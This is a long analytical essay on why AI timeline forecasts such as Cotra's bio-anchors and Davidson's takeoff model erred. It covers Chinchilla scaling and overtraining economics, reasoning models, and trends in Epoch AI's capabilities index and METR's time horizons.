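In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model by letting AI speed up its own development. As AI systems take over more tasks, they attract investment and do part of the research on chips and methods, so effective compute grows faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that Davidson predicted about three years between AI that could do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. The median date moved from 2053 to 2043, or to about 2040 in the central scenario of the interactive version.

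*The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (Crox, 2025) compared that version with Epoch AI's data. The model had assumed that effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, but it actually grew about 12-fold. Using the observed rates moved the forecast date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox's second change had a larger effect. Davidson had assumed that full automation would take 10³⁶ operations with the methods of 2022. Crox lowered this to 2 × 10³² by guessing that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the work in AI research, then applying Davidson's estimate of how much more compute the rest would take. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox acknowledges that the 2.5% is hard to check, and using a range of 1% to 10% is one reason the scenarios run from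 2026 to the mid-2030s.

Crox's method avoids the dispute over whether Chinchilla makes the forecast date earlier or later. It extrapolates from what current systems can do at their level of effective compute and doesn't use the size of the brain, so any saving in compute makes the date earlier.

Drawing on Crox's comparison, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review concludes that Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected methods to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%, or threefold. According to the review, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year overall, instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

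These figures differ from Crox's own, and so does the share of the error that they assign to methods (own arithmetic).

| Source | Expected yearly growth | Observed yearly growth | Share of the gap due to methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | 3.6 times | 10.7 times | ln(3.0/1.3) / ln(10.7/3.6) ≈ 77% |
| Crox | 2.5 times | 12 times | ln(3.0/1.23) / ln(12/2.5) ≈ 57% |

Methods account for more than half in both cases. In Crox's version, much of the rest comes from forecasting too little training compute, whereas according to the review, Cotra and Davidson got spending and hardware prices about right. The review also says that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but in Crox's account the new growth rates alone move the date only to late 2034.

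The review describes the distance that Cotra's forecast had to cover as twelve orders of magnitude. Dividing that by constant growth gives a rough idea of what each error was worth (own arithmetic, counting from 2020):

- with 3.6-fold growth, as expected: 21.6 years
- the same, with Hilton's tenfold larger requirement: 23.4 years
- with only the rate for methods corrected, from 1.3 to 3.0: 13.1 years
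- with 10.7-fold growth, as observed: 11.7 years

The first line leads to 2042 rather than the 2050s because Cotra expected growth in spending to slow down. Using Chinchilla's exponent moves the date by less than two years, while changing the rate of improvement in methods moves it by more than eight. The two partly overlap, since Chinchilla is itself an improvement in method. A threefold gain every year compounds to a 243-fold gain in five years, and Chinchilla's 1.7-fold to fourfold gain would be between a tenth and a quarter of that on a logarithmic scale (own arithmetic). The rate of 3.0 is uncertain, since Anson Ho's range runs from 2 to 50. If the true rate was at the bottom of that range, methods accounted for less of the error.

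Cotra had identified the weak point in her model when she wrote that, of its four main parts, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on a narrow, well-defined test like this one, but not on transformative AI. Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks. AlexNet's task was easy and had little room left for improvement, so methods at the frontier were improving faster than the study suggested. Her adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction. Even without it, the calculation above would have given about 18 years (own arithmetic), so most of the error came from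 relying on the study.

Some readers of the review suspect social pressure instead. They argue that if Cotra had used a higher rate for methods, she might have adjusted something else to keep a date that sounded reasonable. Her 2022 revision reached 2040 mostly by changing other inputs, which shows that she had room to do so. Cotra herself wrote that fear of looking unreasonable might be slowing her revisions, and that her friends' belief in early dates might be pushing her the other way. But hardly any other measurements of algorithmic progress existed in 2020, and she flagged her rate as weak, which would be odd if she had chosen it to protect a conclusion.

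### Yudkowsky on new paradigms and Hobbhahn on fixed numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the approach in 2021. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a change in how people build AI that no yearly rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Aviation went through a change of this kind between 1900, when nobody could build an aeroplane at any price, and 1920, when people could. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky answered that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions about the arrival of transformative AI that Cotra's report explicitly did not make.

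Astral Codex Ten finds that no such change had happened by early 2026. It counts the models that reason at length before answering as a bend in the trend, but one too small to explain the error. Yudkowsky's reasoning about the date has held up better. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first, so AI should come earlier than Cotra's median either way. Chinchilla was a modest example of what worried him, because it overturned one of the inputs to Cotra's model within two years. The model could be updated by changing one exponent, which is some evidence for Cotra's approach, but people who knew the model well still couldn't agree which way the date should move.

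Hobbhahn kept Cotra's framework and changed the inputs. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years, put more weight on short horizons, and made the model about 30 times smaller. His median was 2036, but in December 2023 he added that he expected 2030 or earlier. The smaller model affects the forecast far more than Chinchilla's correction to the exponent. We calculate that it lowers the compute requirement by a factor of 500 if data grows as N^0.8 and 1,000 if data grows as N. At 3.6-fold annual growth, these reductions are equivalent to 4.9 and 5.4 years.

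His more general objection was that the model used single fixed numbers for the rates of progress in hardware and methods, instead of probability distributions that change over time. By the calculation above, a forecaster in 2020 who gave equal chances to methods improving 1.3-fold and 3-fold a year would have put half of the probability around 2033 and half around 2042. Cotra's forecast, which used a single value, gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median, according to Astral Codex Ten. According to the review, formally testing how the date responds to such distributions would have identified algorithmic progress as the crucial input. In the discussion of *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reader describes facing the same problem in another report, where reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. That report explained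 the spread in its introduction and then focused on a flowchart of possible developments and how to respond to each.

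## Training smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to run

Cotra's forecast depended on the arrival of a model that needs about as much computation to run as a brain, while developers were trying to make good models as cheap to run as possible. Chinchilla's rule ignores the cost of running a model. A company that serves a model to millions of people must perform about two operations per parameter for every token, so a smaller model saves it money every day. Within a year of DeepMind's paper, Meta was training its small Llama models on many times more text than the rule recommends.

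### Adding the cost of use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the model that is cheapest over its whole life. The developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens to minimise

6N × (training tokens) + 2N × (tokens served)

while keeping the pretraining loss at a fixed level. Tokens served include both what users send and what the model writes. DeepMind had fixed the compute and minimised the loss, so this is the same problem turned round.

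Sardana and colleagues found no general formula for the answer and solved the problem numerically. The condition that the best model must meet is short, though. With D for training tokens, S for tokens served, and the two penalties from DeepMind's loss formula, it is (own derivation)

α × size penalty = β × data penalty × (1 + S/3D)

If nobody uses the model, S is zero and the condition is the same as Chinchilla's. As S grows, the best model has fewer parameters and more training, so its size penalty is larger and its data penalty is smaller. The change is small when S is well below D.

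Sardana and colleagues recommend training a 6-billion-parameter model on 1.18 times as much data to match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model, if it will serve 100 billion tokens. To match a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and serve 10 trillion tokens, they recommend 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28% of the total compute.

They used DeepMind's published constants. With the corrected ones, the second example gives 11.6 billion parameters, 2.45 trillion training tokens and a saving of 43% (own arithmetic). The saving is larger because the original model needs less training under the corrected constants, so running it makes up more of the total.

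The number of operations is also a poor guide to cost. Chips typically reach 40 to 60% of their top speed in training but can fall to about 1% when the model generates answers, because it produces one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues estimate that a Chinchilla-style model with 70 billion parameters, serving 2 trillion tokens, needs only 1.3% more operations than the model that needs the fewest, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

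All this assumes that the developer can predict demand before training starts. It also assumes that two models with the same loss get the same amount of use, although people may use the smaller one more because it answers faster.

### Halving a 70-billion-parameter model

Chinchilla itself makes a good example. DeepMind trained its 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Suppose a developer wants the same loss from a model half the size. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the calculation is (own arithmetic):

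1. Chinchilla's size penalty is 482.01 / (70 × 10⁹)^0.3478 ≈ 0.0815, and its data penalty is 2,085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 0.0752.
2. Halving the model multiplies the size penalty by 2^0.3478 ≈ 1.27, to 0.1037. That adds 0.0222 to the loss.
3. The data penalty has to fall by the same amount, to 0.0530. This takes (0.0752 / 0.0530)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 2.6 times the data, or 3.65 trillion tokens.
4. Training compute rises from 5.88 × 10²³ to 7.66 × 10²³ operations, a factor of 1.3.
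5. Each token served now takes 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations. The extra training therefore pays for itself after 1.78 × 10²³ / (7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.5 trillion tokens.

A service that handles ten billion tokens a day would reach the break-even point in a little over eight months. If an operation costs 50 times as much when answering as when training, because chips run at 1% of their top speed instead of 50%, the break-even point falls to about 51 billion tokens, or five days (own arithmetic). DeepMind's published constants, before rounding, imply that the smaller model needs only 1.83 times the data and is 8% cheaper even to train, which would oddly make Chinchilla's actual size the wrong choice even before counting the cost of running it.

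Halving the model a second time is far more expensive (own arithmetic).

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Tokens served to break even with Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | – |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 2.5 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 24 trillion |

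Below about 10.7 billion parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds Chinchilla's two penalties together, and no amount of text makes up for it.

### Whether the loss keeps falling

DeepMind had rarely trained a model on more than 100 tokens per parameter, so nobody knew whether its formula held for models trained on thousands. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss was still falling at the end of that range, and so were errors on a broad set of benchmarks. But only the smallest model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the others stopped at 1,000 or fewer.

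More data helped less than the formula predicted. The researchers fitted its constants several times, each time including runs with more tokens per parameter.

| Runs included | α | β | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 7.199 | 25.97 | 0.17 |
| Up to 250 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 14.23 | 39.54 | 0.98 |
| Up to 500 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 17.07 | 35.80 | 0.95 |
| All | 0.18 | 0.24 | 33.66 | 138.9 | 1.45 |

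Raising the data for a 150-million-parameter model from 100 to 10,000 tokens per parameter lowers its predicted loss by 0.56 with the constants in the first row, but by only 0.34 with those in the last row (own arithmetic). Even the last fit was poor for the smallest model's longest runs. A forecaster who relies on ordinary training runs will therefore overestimate how much extra text helps a small model, and the break-even point in the Chinchilla example may come later than 2.5 trillion tokens.

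Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, found more regularity. They trained 104 models on three collections of text, with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. Using only small runs, they predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%. That model was 32 times overtrained and took 300 times as much compute as the small runs.

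Benchmarks were harder to predict. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the predicted average error rate over 17 tasks was within 3% of the actual rate, but the prediction for one task, HellaSwag, was off by about 80% for two of the three text collections. Leaving a single 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised the prediction error for one of the averages from 0.05% to 10.64%.

The most useful result for forecasters is that the loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate whatever the number of tokens per parameter. If α and β are equal, as Gadre and colleagues assume, then training on m times the best ratio multiplies the compute needed for a given loss by

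((m^η + m^−η) / 2)^(1/η), with η = α/2

The corrected constants give an η of about 0.178. Tenfold overtraining then takes 1.6 times as much training compute, and hundredfold overtraining takes 5.5 times as much, at any scale (own arithmetic).

### How far developers went

The next table uses data from Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* and the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, which collects figures from developers' own reports. Token counts for the smaller Llama models come from Sardana and colleagues. Models with only one ratio listed use all their parameters for every token.

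| Model | Released | Training tokens | Per parameter | Per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | February 2023 | 1 trillion | 143 | |
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 1.4 trillion | 22 | |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 286 | |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 29 | |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 1,875 | |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 | |
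| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 14 trillion | 519 | |
| Qwen3 32B | May 2025 | 36 trillion | 1,125 | |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 484 |
| OLMo 3 32B | November 2025 | 6 trillion | 188 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion | 29 | 953 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 713 |

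Meta's first large Llama model followed Chinchilla's rule almost exactly, and only the small one departed from it. Fourteen months later, even Meta's 70-billion-parameter model was trained on ten times the recommended data. Developers often train every model in a family on the same text, so the smallest models have extreme ratios of tokens to parameters. Alibaba trained all its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, which is 60,000 tokens per parameter for the 600-million-parameter model.

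Like Trinity Large, the largest recent models are close to Chinchilla's ratio by total parameters but far above it by active ones. For developers who wanted cheap answers, the right-hand column is the better guide. (The figure for Kimi K2.5 includes images as well as text.)

### Harm to fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that too much pretraining can make a model perform worse after this step. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, taken from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, versions pretrained on more data always did better. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse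 on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

To find the cause, the researchers added random noise to the parameters of much smaller models. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Fine-tuning also disturbs the parameters, and with enough extra training, the added damage outweighs the gains.

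Springer and colleagues saw no such harm in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the harm to the smaller model began at around 2,500 (own arithmetic), so the test doesn't show that larger models are immune.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the damage from fine-tuning to the falling learning rate at the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of the run, the damage jumped just when the rate began to fall. Making smaller adjustments during fine-tuning reduced the damage. The falling rate is probably not the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero for all their small models and still found that longer training made them more fragile. But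 if Rofin and colleagues are even partly right, developers can avoid some of the harm without using less data. Forecasters can't assume that a lower pretraining loss will lead to a better finished model.

### Several attempts at each answer

Sardana and colleagues assumed that a model answers each request once. A smaller model can also use its lower running cost to try several times. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts, k, to the problem. The developer has one budget for training, 6ND, and another for answering, 2Nk, and a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. In one of their two versions, the loss formula gains a fourth term that shrinks as attempts increase:

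L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. Both versions recommend much smaller models and far more data than Chinchilla's rule does. In a direct test on LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters answered 49.9% of questions correctly in at least one attempt. The best Chinchilla-style model, with 455 million parameters, reached 27.3% with the same compute for training and answering. That compute allowed the small model about 27 attempts per question and the large one about two (own arithmetic). Small overtrained models also did better on the other seven tasks, and still did after fine-tuning, though the best amount of overtraining was then somewhat lower.

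This way of scoring counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. That suits problems where a program can check the answers, such as code with tests, but a user with 27 different answers and no way to check them gains much less. The tasks were also simple, and on one of them the winning score was 0.14%. Erdil expects the opposite at larger budgets, because a small model may lose track during a long task or miss patterns needed to solve a hard problem. Roberts and colleagues' experiments are too small to settle this.

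### What happened to the forecasts

Before 2023, a forecaster who knew a leading model's training compute could estimate its size fairly well, but overtraining made such estimates unreliable. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same number of parameters, but Llama 3 70B took about ten times as much compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, while the Omdia figures in BizTechReports show almost no growth in the models' size.

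Erdil attributes the shrinkage to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, as well as to demand for cheap answers. He thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled from larger models. If so, the size of the model on sale is weak evidence of the size of the largest model its developer has trained.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, noticed the change early. In April 2023, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, he compared the race for more parameters to the earlier race for faster processor clocks, which had reached a dead end.

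A model's size also stopped indicating its ability. Scientific American reports that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. The 2022 figure is too high, because Chinchilla scored 67.6% that year with 70 billion. Going from 70 billion to 3.8 billion is still an 18-fold reduction in two years (own arithmetic). Overtraining can't explain all of it, because by the corrected formula a model needs at least 10.7 billion parameters to match Chinchilla's loss. Better training text, distillation and other improvements must explain the rest, unless MMLU scores improved more than the loss did.

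Forecasts of running costs based on the expected size of models would have been far too high. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4. At the same price per parameter, the 10-trillion-parameter models that the old trend implied for late 2024 would have cost about $330 (own arithmetic), but GPT-4o cost $10. The price of a fixed level of performance fell even more steeply. According to Scientific American, the price of using a model that scored just over 60% on MMLU fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents. Cheaper hardware and competition also contributed to that drop.

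The same reasoning also led to wrong conclusions about who could run capable models. At one byte per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 10 terabytes of memory, while a 3.8-billion-parameter model fits on an ordinary laptop (own arithmetic). Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models which run on consumer hardware reach the level of the best models within a year. Rules or safety plans based on the assumption that only a few companies can run such models therefore have about a year before that assumption fails. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them, so lower prices per token haven't reduced the total amount of computing.

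Forecasts of model size, and of anything calculated from it, failed because model size stopped growing with compute, and adjusting the old trend line would not have fixed them. Forecasts of loss from training compute needed only a new constant. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, tenfold overtraining delays reaching a given loss by about four months, and hundredfold overtraining delays it by 16 months (calculated here as ln 1.6 / ln 3.6 and ln 5.5 / ln 3.6 years).

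The extra compute stays a constant factor only if developers stop increasing the ratio of tokens to parameters. Suppose they raise it from 20 to 2,000 over four years. The extra compute then grows by a factor of 5.5^(1/4) ≈ 1.5 a year, so training compute that grows 3.6-fold a year lowers the loss only as fast as 2.4-fold growth would under Chinchilla's rule (own arithmetic). A forecaster would see the trend slow during those years, then return to its old rate once the ratio settled.

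## Reasoning models and the faster trend since 2024

A model that costs less to run can write more before it answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before giving an answer. Within six months DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had released their own. Developers were now using compute for reinforcement learning and for generating answers, and forecasts based on pretraining included neither.

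### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Developers make a reasoning model by further training a pretrained model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the program checks them. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Attempts in which the model tries a second method or identifies a mistake succeed more often, so training makes these behaviors more common and the answers longer.

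The longer answers use more compute every time someone uses the model, but they give the developer more ability from the same pretraining. If the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it needs 41 times as many operations as for the answer alone (our calculation, using made-up lengths). Repeated attempts at each question, as in the experiments by Roberts and colleagues, also trade more compute per question for more ability.

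DeepSeek's models show how large the gain can be. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on its ordinary model V3 and released it 25 days later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts V3's training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations and R1's at 4.0 × 10²⁴, or 18% more. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 139.7.

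Meta's Llama 3.1 models give an idea of how much more compute a 6.6-point gain would take from pretraining alone, because Meta trained all three sizes on about the same amount of text. From smallest to largest, they score 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0. Ten times the compute adds about 8 points across all three models, but only about 4.5 between the two larger ones. At those rates, gaining 6.6 points would take 7 to 30 times as much pretraining compute (own arithmetic). The scores are uncertain by several points, but a second pair of models shows a similar gain from reasoning. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B from July 2025 scores 5.7 points higher than the non-reasoning version from the same month.

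### What training compute stopped predicting

A forecast that uses only pretraining compute does not account for these gains. The next table compares Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

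| Model | Released | Training compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 18 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 27 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 137 minutes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 54 minutes |

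Kimi K2 Thinking was trained with a fifth of GPT-4's compute but has ten times its time horizon. Grok 4's time horizon is slightly shorter than GPT-5's, even though Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much compute to train. Better data and other methods account for some of these differences, and the compute figures are rough. For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning used between 10% and 100% as much compute as pretraining.

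GPT-5 is the clearest case of a forecast being wrong about both training compute and performance. If OpenAI's training compute had grown 3.6-fold per year after GPT-4, GPT-5 would have taken about 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, seven times Epoch AI's estimate. Yet its score rose by 24 points, while the old trend for models without reasoning would have given a rise of about 15 (own arithmetic).

Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the large non-reasoning model that OpenAI had released a little over five months earlier. GPT-5 still scored 12.4 points higher. The compute estimate is plausible but hard to check. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 is 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, which is only a guess, it used 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, just above that range.

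Epoch AI expected this to be an exception, with GPT-6 using more compute again. Statements from developers support this expectation. According to Epoch AI, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep increasing reinforcement learning at its current pace for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. After that, they would have to increase total compute to continue.

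### The break in the capabilities index

Epoch AI first measured the change in trend with 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. Its researchers fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set a new record on the index, and tried 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The lines fit best with the change on 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times and a date between March 2023 and August 2024.

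All of those dates are before the first reasoning model, but reasoning could still be the cause, because the early dates may come from requiring the lines to meet. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to 10 record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and 13 with it, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. These are the lines that rise by 6 and 14 points a year. In September 2024 the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024 (own arithmetic). A method that doesn't allow for a jump will therefore put the break several months too early.

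In April 2026, Epoch AI published a test that compared eight kinds of curve on four metrics. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of the metrics: the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test is good evidence of a speed-up but not of its exact shape.

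A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers haven't aimed reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. But Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. It is still unclear whether progress on other kinds of work sped up as much.

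### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it calculates a time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In one common form,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

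where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the probability is one half. METR then plots the time horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend.

The doubling time of AI time horizons has shortened in several steps. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the original figure of about 7 months, for 2019 to 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put it at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The change from 7 months to 3.6 raises annual growth from 3.3-fold to tenfold (own arithmetic). At the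 new rate, public models would reach a month of work, about 167 hours, in 9 months instead of 18.

Errors in the human completion times don't seem to explain the change. METR measured these times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January 2026 collection and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for this uncertainty and for people's failed attempts, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed attempts raised the time horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could change too, but this possible bias remains untested.

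A minute of human time also doesn't always represent the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed the 3-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 (March 2023) and o1 (December 2024), which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. This may explain some of the apparent speed-up in 2024, but it can't explain the faster doubling since then, which took place on longer tasks, where difficulty again rises steadily with length.

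The trend is a weaker guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with measurements inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. METR warns that its own tasks are cleaner than most real work and that models do worse on messy tasks.

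The result for a single model can also be misleading. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra says that when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, she forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026. Weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours, which made her forecast look far too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her forecast, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

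### A one-time catch-up or a lasting change

Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training compute, so a developer could multiply it many times without buying many more chips, and ability could rise quickly while that lasted. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as total training compute. On this view, the faster trend is a temporary catch-up, and when it ends, progress will return to its earlier rate from a higher level.

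Compute estimates suggest that reinforcement learning quickly closed much of its compute gap with pretraining. DeepSeek used almost a fifth as much compute for R1's reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Epoch AI assumed a ratio of about a tenth for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, and up to one for Grok 4 three months later. If these figures are roughly right, the leading companies could increase reinforcement learning compute at most about tenfold from its spring 2025 level before it matched pretraining.

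The slowdown hasn't clearly begun. The reasoning models in Epoch AI's data follow a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, when they were about 18 points above the old trend, or nearly three years ahead at its rate (own arithmetic). No public model in the data beat Claude Fable 5 in the next two months. Extended to mid-August, the line reaches 164.5, two points above that model's score, but a gap of that size is within the normal scatter. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November also shows no sign of a slowdown.

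This doesn't prove that the faster rate will last. The companies' limit of one or two years runs until early 2027, and another improvement could hide the end of this one. For example, the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models began to fall faster in 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes that to OpenAI fixing two years of trouble with pretraining, which would be a second catch-up.

The two views soon give different dates. Another 18 points would take about 15 months from June 2026 at 14 points a year, but almost three years at 6 points a year (own arithmetic).

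Greenblatt's evidence counts against the simplest version of the catch-up explanation. In early 2025, he saw good reasons to think that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce 8-hour time horizons by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He wrote that developers did greatly increase reinforcement learning, but that no very large jump followed. Instead, progress followed a faster trend, which is harder to explain by a single quick increase in compute.

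### Spending more on each answer

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that higher spending on inference drove much of the recent progress. If so, the cost of each task would rise until AI was no longer cheaper than people, and then the trend would slow. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues the opposite.

A reader commenting on the Redwood post proposes a simple test: compare how fast the cost of a task doubles with how fast the time horizon doubles. Rising costs alone aren't a problem, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them. If a person costs $100 an hour and an AI model does a one-hour task for $1, the model stays a hundred times cheaper as long as its cost doubles whenever the task length doubles. If its cost quadruples each time instead, a 32-hour task costs $1,024 against $3,200 for a person, and a 128-hour task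 costs $16,384 against $12,800 (own arithmetic). Costs would end the trend only in the second case.

Epoch AI's scores provide some indirect evidence on both sides. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI built for quick answers, scored 143.6 in May 2026, 15 points below GPT-5.5, which came out twelve days earlier. Extending the old trend for models without reasoning to that date gives 143.1 (own arithmetic). The quick model therefore scored about what it would have if reasoning models had never appeared, which suggests that the extra ability depends heavily on compute spent while answering. This is only one model, though, and OpenAI may not have tried to make it as capable as possible.

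Small models have caught up with older large ones. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 146.3 in March 2026, within a point of o3's score eleven months earlier. A small model could make up the difference by writing far more tokens, but developers also seem to have become better at getting more ability from each computing operation. More spending probably explains part of the jump when reasoning models arrived, but it is a weaker explanation for nearly two years of steady gains, in which cheaper models kept reaching the previous year's level.

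### The trend at each company

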